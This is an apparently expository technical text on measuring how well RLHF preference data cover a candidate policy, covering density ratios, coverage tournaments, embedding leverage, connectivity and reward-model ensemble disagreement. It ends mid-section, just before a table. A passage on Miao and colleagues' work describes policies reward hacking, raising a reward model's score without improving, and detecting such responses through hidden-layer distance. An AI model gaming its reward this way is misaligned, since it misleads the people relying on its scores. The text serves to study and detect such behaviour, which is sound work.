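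A stand-in can make coverage look better or worse than it is. One that starts from the same base model as the candidate will probably retain some of the candidate's output patterns, which makes coverage look better. Suppose 99% of its output follows the data source exactly and 1% follows the candidate. No estimated ratio can then exceed 100, and the estimated KL is at most about 4.6 nats, even if the true value is 30. On new dataset responses, the stand-in's loss exceeds that of the true source by at most about 0.01 nats per response, so a validation test would not reveal the problem. A stand-in from an unrelated model family may instead give the candidate's phrasing too little probability, which makes coverage look worse.

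Chen and colleagues prove a partial guarantee for models trained this way. It bounds the share of the data source's responses to which a model gives at most 1/N of their true probability, which one could call the *reverse profile*. If the class of models contains the true source, the reverse profile shrinks roughly in proportion to the complexity of the class divided by the number of responses. The bound does not explicitly depend on response length.

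KL from the source to the model has no such protection. Suppose one response in 10,000 is of a rare kind. A dataset of 10,000 responses has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. If it contains none, a model that copies the dataset's frequencies gives those responses zero probability, so KL is infinite, but the reverse profile is only 0.0001. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained small models to find paths through graphs. KL grew in proportion to path length, but the reverse profile did not.

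Their chain rule for coverage profiles turns this into a statement about the candidate. For any M and K, the share of the candidate's responses with a true ratio of at least M is no smaller than

(share with an estimated ratio of at least M × K) − M × (the stand-in's reverse profile at K).

Suppose 40% of the candidate's responses have estimated ratios of 1,000 or more, and the stand-in's reverse profile at 100 is at most 1%. Then at least 30% of the candidate's responses have true ratios of 10 or more. The developer cannot check the 1% figure directly because it depends on mu. Low estimated ratios do not prove that coverage is good, as in the example of the stand-in that had kept 1% of the candidate's habits.

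Probably no class of models contains the true distribution of human writing, and the guarantee can fail without that assumption. Chen and colleagues construct an example in which the source answers every prompt with a fair coin toss and the class has only two models. One model is somewhat wrong on the common prompts. The other is exact on those, but on a rare type of prompt it gives one of the two answers too little probability, say a thousandth of the true value. Maximum likelihood can choose the second model however large the dataset is, because small gains on many prompts outweigh a large loss on a few. A stand-in may therefore be least accurate on unusual prompts, where coverage is most likely to be in doubt.

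A developer can get a rough idea of how large the errors are by testing the classifier or the stand-in on a model whose probabilities they can compute. They generate answers to the dataset's prompts with that model, making a practice dataset the same size as the real one. They then estimate the ratios as if the probabilities were unknown and compare the estimates with the exact ratios. The errors will probably be larger on the real dataset if people wrote it, since a language model is easier to imitate than many human writers.

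### Calculating the ratio for a mixture of known models

If known models wrote the whole dataset, the developer can calculate the ratio exactly. When model k wrote a fraction a_k of the responses and has distribution p_k,

mu(y|x) = a_1 × p_1(y|x) + a_2 × p_2(y|x) + …

Each response needs one scoring pass through every model. The developer has to add the models' probabilities, weighted by each model's share of the data, not average their logarithms. If two models each wrote half of the data and assign a response log-probabilities of −200 and −230, the correct value of log mu is −200.7. Averaging the log-probabilities would give −215 and make the density ratio more than a million times too large.

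The sum is also the right choice when the dataset records which model wrote each response. Suppose the candidate and model 1 each write a certain response 1% of the time, while model 2 writes it once in a million attempts. If model 2 wrote the copy in the dataset, dividing by its probability alone gives a ratio of 10,000. Dividing by the mixture gives 2, which correctly reflects how often the response appears in the whole dataset. Weights based only on the probability under the model that wrote the response are correct on average but vary far more.

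For preference pairs, the calculation must match how the dataset's creators paired the models. UltraFeedback draws several distinct models for each prompt, so no two responses to a prompt come from the same model. If the creators used the 17 models equally often, the probability of a pair is the average of p_j(y1|x) × p_k(y2|x) over all 272 ordered choices of two different models. If each model could also receive any of ten hidden instructions, there would be 170 distributions to score.

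Sometimes the developer knows which models wrote the responses but not what share each model wrote. The developer can start with equal shares, calculate the probability that each model wrote each response, average each model's probabilities across the responses to get new shares, and repeat until the shares stop changing. If the dataset's creators sent coding questions to one model and essay prompts to another, the developer needs to estimate separate shares for each kind of prompt.

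When some of the models are unavailable, a model trained on their responses can replace them. Its errors matter only for responses to which the available models assign little probability, because the available models dominate the sum for other responses.

### Ranking models with a tournament

Chen and colleagues propose two procedures that compare models without estimating mu. They ask which of m models best covers a dataset, which means having the lowest reverse profile. The unknown mu appears in the numerator of that ratio, and each rival model takes its place in turn. The first procedure gives model pi_i the score

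maximum over j of the share of dataset responses with pi_j(y|x)/pi_i(y|x) ≥ N,

and selects the model with the lowest score. If some rival gives many of the dataset's responses N times as much probability, pi_i is probably underrating them.

The guarantee holds for any a between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − delta, the selected model's reverse profile at N^(1+a) is at most a constant times

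(lowest reverse profile of any model at N^a) + 1/N^(1−a) + log(m/delta)/n.

With 20 checkpoints, 10,000 responses, N = 10,000, a = 0.25 and delta = 0.05, the last two terms are 0.001 and 0.0006. However, the threshold is looser, because the theorem compares the selected model at 100,000 with the best model at 10. The middle term arises because even a perfect model can lose some comparisons, since a bad competing model can assign N times the true probability to as many as 1/N of the source's responses. The procedure needs only 200,000 scoring passes for the 20 checkpoints, followed by simple arithmetic on the stored log-probabilities.

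The second procedure corrects for those undeserved losses. It gives pi_i the score

maximum over j of [ share of dataset responses − 2N^a × share of pi_i's own responses ],

where both shares count the responses that pi_j makes at least N times as likely as pi_i does. If pi_i matched the data source exactly, the two shares would be equal on average, so a bad rival could not raise its score. The 1/N^(1−a) term then disappears from the guarantee, and the selected model's reverse profile at 2N^(1+a) is at most of the order of log(m/delta)/n.

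This requires some model in the pool to give every possible response a probability within a factor of N^a of the source's, with N^(1−2a) at least 8. For N = 100 and a = 0.2, that factor is 2.5. Spread evenly over 300 tokens, it allows an error of only 0.3% per token, which no real model is likely to achieve. The procedure also takes more compute, because sampling one new response per prompt from each of the 20 checkpoints adds 200,000 responses and about four million scoring passes.

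Chen and colleagues tested the first procedure on two types of graph problem that required opposite rules and that the model could not tell apart. One type made up 90% of the data. KL kept falling throughout training, but after some point the model improved on the common type while getting worse on the rare one, and its reverse profile worsened. The tournament picked a checkpoint that was more likely to find a correct path within N attempts than the checkpoint with the lowest KL was. The task is artificial, but many preference datasets also have one dominant kind of prompt and several rare ones.

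Tournament scores rank models but do not measure coverage. If every checkpoint gives almost no probability to the same 30% of the dataset, the ratios between their probabilities can all be near 1 and their scores all zero. Adding one better model would change every score. A high score does give a lower bound on how much of the source a model covers poorly. If a rival makes 30% of the dataset's responses at least 1,000 times as likely as pi_i does, then, apart from sampling error, pi_i gives at least 20% of the source's responses no more than a hundredth of their true probability.

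The tournaments also measure how well a candidate covers the dataset, rather than how well the dataset covers the candidate. As with KL(mu || pi), a candidate can do well on this reverse profile while the data miss much of what it writes. The reverse direction is the right one for choosing a stand-in sampler, since the sampler's reverse profile appears in the bound above. It also suits choosing a model for best-of-N sampling or further training, where the dataset contains good responses and the model must be able to produce them.

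### Likelihood proxies

Cheaper substitutes use only the candidate's or the reference policy's probabilities. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), a 2024 variant of DPO, multiplies the loss on each pair by pi(y_w|x) × pi(y_l|x), so that pairs the current policy might have written count for more. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a proper correction needs the density ratio. WPO's weights are correct, up to a constant, only if the data source gives every response the same probability. They consider the weights a reasonable heuristic when the source is unavailable. (Some ensemble-based versions of DPO handle an unknown data distribution by other means.)

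No writer produces all responses with nearly equal probability. In the four-response example, the data weighted for candidate B would represent a policy proportional to mu × pi. Response 4 would make up 5.6% of that policy's output, although it makes up half of B's. Responses 1 and 2, which B gives only 20% of the time, would make up 81%. The weights therefore favour responses that are common under both distributions and still underrepresent response 4, which the data cover badly.

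Ackermann and colleagues found mixed results when comparing WPO with DPO, although they describe WPO as a consistent improvement. WPO won more often than DPO in three of six settings, by at most 3.3 percentage points, and less often in the other three, by at most 3.1. Most of those figures come from single runs.

The WPO weight measures how predictable a dataset response is to the candidate, which depends on how varied the source's writing is as well as how well the candidate matches the source. For example, if the candidate and the source are the same model, with an average uncertainty of 1 nat per token, a 300-token response has a density ratio of exactly 1, although its probability is typically about 10^−130 under both.

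Another proxy is the log-probability gap, log pi_ref(y_w|x) − log pi_ref(y_l|x). *P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, treats a strongly negative gap as a sign that the data came from a source other than the model. The paper's measure averaged −58.5 on RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections to model answers, and was negative for 68.3% of pairs. It averaged 12.4 and 45.6 on two sets of pairs that the model generated itself.

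The gap measures whether the reference policy already assigns a higher probability to the preferred response, which may help predict how hard a pair is to learn. But subtraction removes the information about coverage. A pair of responses with log-probabilities of −20 each has a gap of zero, and so does a pair with −500 each, although the second pair may be far less typical of the model. Length can also create a gap, because at 1 nat per token, a preferred response that is 50 tokens longer will have a log-probability about 50 nats lower. Among the pairs with the average of 45.6, 44.2% had a negative gap, although the model had written both responses. Zhang and colleagues also use the gap to discard the most extreme pairs before training, which is easier to defend because it doesn't require a claim about where the data came from.

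## Measuring support with text embeddings

A density ratio counts a paraphrase as a different response. Suppose a dataset's source answers a cooking question with "Cooked rice keeps for about a month in the freezer", and the candidate writes "You can freeze cooked rice for roughly a month". The source may almost never use the candidate's wording, which makes the density ratio very large. But people would probably rate the two answers equally, and a reward model that has learned from one should be able to score the other.

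With embeddings, a developer can give the dataset credit for the first answer. An embedding is a vector that a model assigns to a text, so that similar texts have nearby vectors. The developer embeds the dataset's responses and the candidate's, then measures how well the dataset's embeddings surround or span the candidate's. This requires sample responses from both sources but no probabilities.

### When similar texts have similar rewards

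The method needs an assumption about rewards. The weaker version is smoothness, which means that responses with nearby embeddings have similar rewards. The stronger version is linearity:

r(x,y) = theta · phi(x,y),

where phi(x,y) is a fixed embedding of the prompt and response together, and theta is a list of weights to learn from the comparisons.

Huang, Xia and colleagues provide some evidence for smoothness in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026). They compared the hidden states, or internal vectors, that a language model computes for different responses. Two preferred responses, or two rejected ones, had more similar hidden states than a preferred and a rejected response did, and the gap widened in deeper layers. Responses with more similar hidden states also received more similar scores from a reward model. These results are averages, but a coverage guarantee needs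 nearby responses to have similar rewards even in unusual cases. For example, two answers that differ by one digit in a drug dose will have nearly the same embedding but could deserve very different rewards.

A developer can test whether an embedding contains enough information by training a small reward model on it. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reusing Embeddings*, using 2,048-dimensional embeddings from Gemma 2B and labels from another reward model. Their small models matched a fully trained Gemma 2B reward model on harmlessness, and did at least as well when labels were scarce or very noisy. They fell behind on helpfulness, and having more or better labels helped the full model more. Either the embeddings lacked information that matters for helpfulness or the small models failed to extract it.

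Steier warns that guarantees for linear rewards can give false confidence when applied to arbitrary neural network features. If a linear model on the chosen embeddings predicts held-out preferences much worse than a full reward model does, there is little reason to trust the scores in the next subsection.

### Leverage scores

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) analyze the linear case in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. A comparison gives information about theta only along the difference between its two responses' feature vectors. For each pair in the dataset, let z = phi(x,y1) − phi(x,y2), and let V, the covariance matrix of these differences, be the average of z × z^T over all pairs. V is large in directions that the dataset compares often.

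Now take any direction u in which one wants to predict a change in reward. The prediction's error is (theta_hat − theta) · u, where theta_hat is the estimate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

error in direction u ≤ (root-mean-square error on the dataset's own comparisons) × sqrt( u^T × V^(−1) × u ).

The first factor measures how well the reward model fits the data, and the second measures coverage. The square of the second factor is the leverage score:

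leverage(u) = u^T × (V + lambda × I)^(−1) × u.

The small number lambda keeps the score finite in directions that no comparison covers, and I is the identity matrix.

Suppose there are two features, detail and length, and 10,000 pairs. In 9,900 pairs, one response is one unit longer and one unit more detailed than the other. In the remaining 100, the longer response is one unit *less* detailed. With detail first and length second,

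V = [ 1, 0.98 ; 0.98, 1 ].

Two candidates might both write responses that average one unit longer than the data's. One might also add a unit of detail, while the other loses a unit of detail because it pads its answers. The last row assumes that the two responses in each pair have nearly equal rewards.

| | Longer and more detailed | Longer and padded |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in (detail, length) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
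| Straight-line distance from the data's average | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Leverage, with lambda near zero | 1.01 | 100 |
| Standard error of the predicted reward change | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Straight-line distance cannot tell the candidates apart, but the reward model's prediction for the padded one is ten times less certain. Another 10,000 pairs of the common kind would leave that standard error at 0.2, while 100 more of the uncommon kind would reduce it to 0.14. (Choosing pairs in this way is the subject of optimal design.)

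For a whole policy, Zhu and colleagues use the coefficient

C_phi(pi) = sqrt( leverage(u) ), where u = average of phi(x,y) under pi − v.

The vector v is a reference point. Since only differences in reward matter, subtracting the same v from every response's features doesn't change which policy is best, but it can greatly change the coefficient. In the paper's example, one prompt has two responses with features (1,1) and (1,0). Every comparison has a difference of (0,1) or (0,−1), so the data contain no information about the first feature's weight. The coefficient for the first response grows without limit as lambda shrinks if v = 0, but is at most 1 if v = (1,0). Not knowing the first feature's weight does no harm here because both responses have the same value for that feature.

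They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. The data's average feature vector is also a natural choice, because C_phi then measures how well the comparisons determine the candidate's advantage over the data source. If lambda is zero and theta can take any value, the result equals the coefficient C_G of Zhan and colleagues for linear rewards.

The regret bound is C_phi for the policy the learner hopes to match, multiplied by a factor of order sqrt(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs. A further factor accounts for lopsided comparisons, and lambda adds a small term. The guarantee requires pessimism. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that maximizes the fitted reward has regret of at least 0.1 on average, however large the dataset is, while the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks like 1/sqrt(n).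 They also prove that no method can improve on the bound's dependence on C_phi, d and n in the worst case.

Averaging the features before computing leverage can hide problems. If a candidate pads half its answers and compresses the other half, its average features may equal the data's, making C_phi zero. Under a linear reward, the errors on the two halves cancel in the average, but training on the same reward model could move the policy toward whichever half the reward model overrates. The leverage of each response's shift from v doesn't cancel, so it is the better score for finding responses to inspect.

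Raw leverage scores are hard to interpret because real embeddings have thousands of features. With lambda at zero, the average leverage of the dataset's own pairs equals the embedding dimension d. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096-dimensional embeddings, so a score of 4,000 is ordinary for that model. New pairs from the same source score higher on average than the pairs used to compute V. Their average is about 6,900 if the feature differences are normally distributed and n is 10,000. A developer should therefore compare the candidate's scores with those of held-out pairs from the dataset. The scores also depend on lambda. A unit step in a direction that no pair covers has a leverage of 1/lambda, which is 100 when lambda is 0.01 and 10,000 when lambda is 0.0001.

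### Counting neighbours within a radius

Nearest-neighbour measures need only smoothness. The simplest one is the share of the candidate's responses that have at least one dataset response within a distance epsilon. Suppose the true reward and the reward model each change by at most L per unit of distance. For a candidate response whose nearest neighbour in the dataset lies within epsilon,

reward error ≤ reward error on that neighbour + 2 × L × epsilon.

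The bound is only as good as the radius. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, choose one from the data. They study how much of the range of human writing language models reproduce, but their procedure carries over to preference data:

1. Embed a reference sample of human texts. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to keep enough directions for 90% of the variance.
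2. For each reference text, find the distance to its 15th nearest neighbour in the sample. Set epsilon to the median of these distances.
3. Calculate the share of model outputs within epsilon of a reference text, and the share of reference texts within epsilon of a model output.
4. Repeat with an equally large sample of held-out human texts in place of the model outputs.

The tasks were listing uses for a rope, naming ten unrelated words, and writing short Harry Potter stories. The model figures are averages over five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each run at two temperatures.

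| Task | Model outputs near a human text | Held-out human texts near a human text | Human texts near a model output | Human texts near a held-out human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rope uses | 94.4% | 90.0% | 35.2% | 88.9% |
| Unrelated words | 97.7% | 93.0% | 38.6% | 89.4% |
| Harry Potter stories | 96.6% | 89.9% | 46.7% | 88.5% |

The first two columns are the relevant ones for preference data because they measure whether the candidate's responses have neighbours in the dataset. By that measure, human writing covers these models better than it covers other people, because the models' outputs cluster near the middle of the human distribution, where neighbours are plentiful. The other two columns resemble the reverse profile, and a developer who used them by mistake would conclude that a dataset covers a repetitive candidate badly.

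The 96.6% share is limited evidence of support because the radius for the stories was large, at 0.78 in one typical split. At that distance, two embeddings of length 1 have a cosine similarity of at most 0.69. If L is 2, the bound allows the reward error to grow by 3.1 between neighbours, and a reward gap of 3 corresponds to a 95% preference.

To check what nearness meant, Yang and colleagues had two people and two language models judge 600 nearest-neighbour pairs. For rope uses, the judges found 77% of the human and model texts within the radius clearly similar, compared with 23% of those outside it. Of the story pairs within the radius, 52% were judged clearly similar in theme, 43% in style and 32% in events. Agreement among the judges was moderate, and they did not rate quality, which matters most for a preference. A coherent story and an incoherent one about the same duel at Hogwarts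 could easily be neighbours.

The result depends on the radius, epsilon, and on the encoder, which is the model that produces the embeddings. Yang and colleagues divided the share of human texts that the models reached by the share that held-out humans reached. For rope uses, this ratio rose from 0.21 to 0.76 as they raised epsilon from the 25th to the 90th percentile of the neighbour distances. For stories, the ratio ranged from 0.53 to 0.59 across encoders. It stayed below 1 for every combination of task, model and encoder, so the finding that models reached fewer human texts than people did was much more stable than the size of the ratio. Sample size also matters, since 200 held-out stories reached 66% of the reference stories and 2,000 reached 89%. Two datasets can be compared on such a measure only with the same encoder, the same radius and equal numbers of responses.

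A smaller radius would make the smoothness bound more useful, but in a high-dimensional space it quickly leaves every response without neighbours. The story embeddings had 159 dimensions after step 1. If texts filled that space evenly, keeping the same coverage with half the radius would require 2^159, or about 7 × 10^47, times as many texts. Zhu and colleagues point out that the features of meaningful text usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension. But even with 20 dimensions, the factor is about a million. Distances also become less informative in high dimensions. Among normally distributed points in 159 dimensions, the distances between random pairs typically differ from their average by only about 6%, so a slight change in epsilon can turn a covered response into an uncovered one.

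### Mahalanobis distance and hidden layers

The Mahalanobis distance avoids choosing neighbours by treating the dataset as one cloud of points:

D(y) = sqrt( (phi(x,y) − m)^T × S^(−1) × (phi(x,y) − m) ),

where m is the average embedding of the dataset's responses and S is their covariance. Like leverage, it gives more weight to shifts in directions where the data vary little. The two differ in that S describes how single responses vary, while V describes how the two responses in a pair differ.

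Because of this difference, variation in topic can hide differences in quality. Most of the variation among a dataset's responses comes from their prompts, since answers about tax differ greatly from answers about poetry. Suppose that in some direction the variance between prompts is 19 and the variance among responses to one prompt is 1. If the candidate shifts every answer by 3 in that direction, the shift is three standard deviations relative to other answers to the same prompt, but only 0.67 relative to the whole dataset. If the dataset has several responses per prompt, subtracting their average embedding from the embedding of each answer to that prompt removes most of this problem.

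Another option is to measure distance in the reward model's hidden layer, which should emphasize whatever the model uses to score responses. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use this to detect reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without improving. They train a reward model with an information bottleneck, a small layer that training penalizes for retaining information about the text that doesn't help predict preferences. They then compute m and S from that layer for responses the policy gave before reinforcement learning, and use them to measure how far later responses lie from those initial ones.

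If the layer's outputs are normally distributed, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each response a p-value. With 128 dimensions, the average squared distance is 128, and only 1% of ordinary responses exceed about 168. Miao and colleagues flag responses with p-values below a threshold such as 0.01 and track the flagged share during training.

Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far outside the cloud, while other responses from the trained policy stayed near it. Penalizing distance from the cloud during training also helped. With Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to one trained with a KL penalty in 57% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, and preferred the KL policy in 13%. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 30% and 24%. The distance-penalized policy won 28% and lost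 24% of helpfulness comparisons against a policy trained with the same reward model and no penalty. GPT-4 looked for known patterns of hacking, so the evidence doesn't extend to unfamiliar ones.

Miao and colleagues did not see this outlier pattern in standard reward models, so a developer cannot assume that an existing reward model's hidden layer will reveal hacking. Their method also measures distance from the wrong set of responses for judging coverage. It uses the initial policy's responses, but the reward model was trained on Anthropic's comparisons, whose responses came from other models. Like the KL penalty, it therefore detects drift from the initial policy rather than from the preference data. Computing m and S from the preference data's responses would fix this, but Miao and colleagues didn't test that version.

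A hidden layer can also discard the feature that makes an unfamiliar response bad. If a reward model has learned little more than to score longer answers higher, padded and thorough answers of the same length have nearly the same hidden vector, so the distance is small where the reward error is large. An embedding from a separate encoder might distinguish them, but it would also register many differences that people don't care about. Reporting the distance in both spaces takes little extra work, and a large gap between the two distances is a reason to read the responses.

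### Which responses the dataset compares

Single-response measures don't account for how the dataset pairs its responses. Suppose one prompt has four responses, with half the comparisons between responses 1 and 2 and half between 3 and 4. Every response is common in the data, but no comparison shows whether people prefer 1 to 3. Adding ten points to the rewards of both 3 and 4 would not change how well the rewards fit the labels.

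Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, capture this with the *connectivity degree*. Let G again be the set of reward functions that the reward model could represent, and let Q be the distribution of responses on which it has to work, such as the candidate policy. For any two functions f and g in G, calculate

[ average of ( (f(y1) − f(y2)) − (g(y1) − g(y2)) )² over the dataset's comparisons ] / [ average variance of f − g among responses to the same prompt from Q ].

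The connectivity degree is the smallest value of this ratio over all f and g. If it is near zero, there are two reward functions that agree on nearly every comparison in the dataset but disagree about the responses in Q, so the labels can't determine which is right.

When every response has its own independent reward, the degree is computed from a graph in which each response is a node and each compared pair is an edge. It equals the number of responses times the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, a standard measure of how hard the graph is to split. For the four responses, with Q uniform, the degree is 0 if the dataset never compares responses across the two halves, and about 0.04 if 1% of the comparisons are between responses 2 and 3. It is 2 if the comparisons are spread evenly around a ring (1 with 2, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, 4 with 1).

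For linear rewards, the connectivity degree is the smallest eigenvalue of

S_Q^(−1/2) × V × S_Q^(−1/2),

where S_Q is the covariance of the features among Q's responses to the same prompt. In the earlier example with detail and length, if the candidate's answers vary independently in both features with variance 1, the degree is 0.02. It would be 1 if half the pairs had a longer, less detailed response. Connectivity complements C_phi because it concerns comparisons *among* the candidate's responses, while C_phi concerns the candidate's average advantage over the data. If the candidate pads every answer by the same amount, padding adds nothing to S_Q, and connectivity will not register it.

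The error bound follows in three steps:

1. The average squared error in predicted reward gaps, for two independent responses from Q, is twice the within-prompt variance of the reward error. By the definition of connectivity, that variance is at most the average squared error on the dataset's comparisons divided by the connectivity degree.
2. If rewards are bounded, the curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss limits the squared error on the comparisons to a multiple of the excess loss, the amount by which the model's true average loss exceeds the lowest possible.
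3. Standard learning theory limits the excess loss by a complexity term that shrinks as the number of labels grows.

The error on Q is therefore at most of the order of complexity/connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues turn this into a bound on accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. For any k > 0,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs whose true reward gap is at least k) − constant × complexity / (k² × connectivity).

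Suppose 90% of test pairs have a gap of at least 0.5, and the constant times the complexity is 0.01. The bound guarantees 86% accuracy when connectivity is 1 and only 50% when it is 0.1. The bound assumes that G contains the true reward and that the dataset's winners and losers are independent draws given the prompt. The second assumption fails when annotators create the winner by editing the loser.

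### Testing connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem with 16 items, each used as both a prompt and a response. A small neural network defined the true rewards, and a second network with the same architecture learned them from comparisons. When they replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the second network learned the order from fewer comparisons. The benefit was largest for pairs whose original rewards were close.

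Next they kept the rewards fixed and varied how the losing responses were chosen. Connectivity was highest, at about 4, when the selection slightly favored low-reward responses. It fell to 0.03 when nearly all the losing responses had very low rewards and to 0.006 when nearly all had very high ones. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

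They attribute this asymmetry to the worst-case definition. The two functions that the data fail to separate may not include the true reward, so accuracy can be good despite low connectivity. Accuracy can be poor despite high connectivity because the bound also requires enough labels and large enough reward gaps.

In a third experiment, they chose the losing responses to maximize connectivity while scaling the true rewards up or down. Small rewards leave small reward gaps between responses, and large rewards lower connectivity by making the comparisons more lopsided. Choosing the losing responses this way raised connectivity at every scale, but it improved accuracy only when the rewards were large, because the gaps were otherwise too small.

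They also generated labels that no Bradley-Terry model could fit exactly, which causes error that better coverage can't remove. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the network approached the best Bradley-Terry approximation, but its predicted preference probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for ordinary labels.

For neural networks, Pukdee and colleagues estimated connectivity by using gradient descent to search for f and g. Estimates from repeated searches usually agreed to within 10%, but the lowest ones varied by 44% to 96%. Any f and g give a ratio at or above the true minimum, so an incomplete search makes coverage look better than it is.

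Their test on real data used linear reward models on frozen Llama 3.1 8B embeddings. They trained four models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts and responses. A strong reward model supplied the test labels. For this test they replaced the variance in the denominator with the average squared disagreement on the test pairs. The margin is the typical reward gap the trained model predicted.

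| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10^−4) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP, which contains Reddit users' preferences between comments, has the highest connectivity but not the best accuracy. Pukdee and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's lead to its larger margins, and the weak results of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to their emphasis on safety. Connectivity helps explain why SHP beat those two despite its small margins, but not why PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. The four datasets also differ in who labelled them and by what standard, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

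This version of connectivity should be 1 when training and test comparisons come from the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 against its own test set. Sampling error probably explains part of the shortfall, because the smallest eigenvalue is difficult to estimate in thousands of dimensions from 10,000 pairs. Connectivity also depends on scale, since doubling all the feature differences in a dataset quadruples it. SHP may therefore score highest partly because its comments contrast more strongly. Comparing connectivity across datasets of the same size is safer than setting a minimum acceptable value.

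A developer can compute the linear version for a candidate without any new labels, using several of its responses per prompt for S_Q. Adding reward functions to G can only lower connectivity or leave it unchanged, so a low value for linear models means a low value for any larger class that contains them. A high value for linear models doesn't show that a full neural network is safe. For the full network, searching for f and g means looking for reward models that fit the same comparisons but disagree about the candidate's responses, and this disagreement may not track embedding distance.

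## Using disagreement among reward models

Many different reward functions can fit the same preference data. If they score the candidate policy's responses similarly, it matters little which one training produces, but if their scores differ, most of them must be wrong about those responses. A developer can check for this by training an ensemble of several reward models on the same dataset and measuring how much their scores disagree. This requires no sampling probabilities or separate text encoder, and it measures coverage for the type of reward model the developer will actually use.

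### Why disagreement indicates poor coverage

Disagreement is related to C_G, the coefficient that measures how wrong a reward function can be about the candidate while fitting the comparisons well. For any reward function f, let A_f be the candidate's advantage according to f, meaning the average of f over the candidate's responses minus its average over the data distribution. Let r be the true reward, and call f plausible if its root-mean-square error on the dataset's comparisons is at most e. If the numerator of C_G uses absolute values, any two plausible functions f and g satisfy

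|A_f − A_g| ≤ |A_f − A_r| + |A_r − A_g| ≤ 2 × C_G × e.

The first step uses the triangle inequality, and the second applies the definition of C_G to each term. If two functions fit the data closely but disagree a lot about the candidate, C_G must be large.

If the reward model can represent the true reward, then the true reward is one of the plausible functions, so the error of any plausible function is no larger than the biggest disagreement between two of them. An ensemble contains only a few of these functions, so it will usually miss the biggest disagreement.

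Suppose the values of A_f among plausible functions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest and lowest of three random draws are 1.7 apart on average, but the middle 99% of the distribution is 5.2 wide. The standard deviation calculated from a three-member ensemble is less than half the true one 22% of the time, compared with about 1% for ten members. Rare alternatives are even easier to miss. If 5% of plausible functions overrate invented citations, 86% of three-member ensembles contain none of them. Training also doesn't draw plausible functions at random. Models with the same architecture, starting point and optimizer tend to end up similar, so adding more of them helps little.

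### Bayesian concentrability

An ensemble estimates average disagreement more naturally than the worst case. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, define a coefficient of this averaged kind. They start from a posterior, a probability distribution over the models of an environment that remain plausible given the data. Bayesian concentrability is

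(average squared error under the policy) / (average squared error on the data),

where both averages run over models drawn from the posterior, and the error is the distance between a model's predictions and the true environment.

This ratio never exceeds the worst-case ratio among the posterior's models, and it can be finite when the worst case is infinite. Suppose 99% of the posterior consists of models with a squared error of 0.01 on the data and 0.02 under the policy. The other 1% have no error on the data and a squared error of 1 under the policy. The worst-case ratio is infinite, but Bayesian concentrability is only about 3. An earlier coefficient, in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021), averages the worst-case ratios over a prior for the true model, so it is infinite whenever the worst-case ratio has a positive probability of being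 infinite.

Ni and colleagues did not define their coefficient for preference data, but one can adapt it by using errors in reward differences. The true reward is unknown, but a Bayesian treats it as a draw from the posterior. If the ensemble is a fair sample from the same posterior, the expected squared difference between the truth and an ensemble member equals that between two members. One can then estimate the coefficient by dividing the members' average squared disagreement on the candidate's responses by their average squared disagreement on the data.

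In a simple experiment by Ni and colleagues, a dataset contained rewards for only one of two possible actions. The ensemble's predictions were about ten times more spread out for the unseen action than for the one in the data.

The average is a reasonable measure for a fixed candidate, but it is less reassuring for a policy still in training, because training pushes the policy towards responses that its reward model overrates. The regret bound of Ni and colleagues reflects this difficulty, since it requires good Bayesian coverage of both the best policy and the policy their method returns. A pessimistic method needs coverage only of the policy it is meant to match.

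### Measuring disagreement

The measurement has five steps:

1. Set aside some prompts for which the dataset has at least two responses. Train several reward models on the rest, giving each a different random seed and a different resample of the prompts, drawn with replacement. Start them from different pretrained models if possible.
2. Sample the candidate's responses to the prompts set aside.
3. Choose one dataset response to each prompt as a baseline. Subtract the score each member gives it from that member's scores for the other responses to the prompt.
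4. For each response, calculate the standard deviation of these differences across members.
5. Average the standard deviations separately for the candidate's responses and the remaining dataset responses, and report the ratio of the two averages.

A ratio near 1 means the members agree on the candidate's responses about as much as they do on new responses from the data source.

The subtraction is necessary because comparisons leave an arbitrary constant in each model's scores. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring reward-model uncertainty, notes that these constants can artificially inflate the standard deviation. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that adjusting each model's average score over the whole dataset can still leave offsets for individual prompts, where one model scores every answer to a prompt higher than the other models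 do. Subtracting a baseline for each prompt removes both kinds of offset.

The following table shows raw scores from three models for four responses to one prompt. The last row gives the standard deviation after subtracting the baseline.

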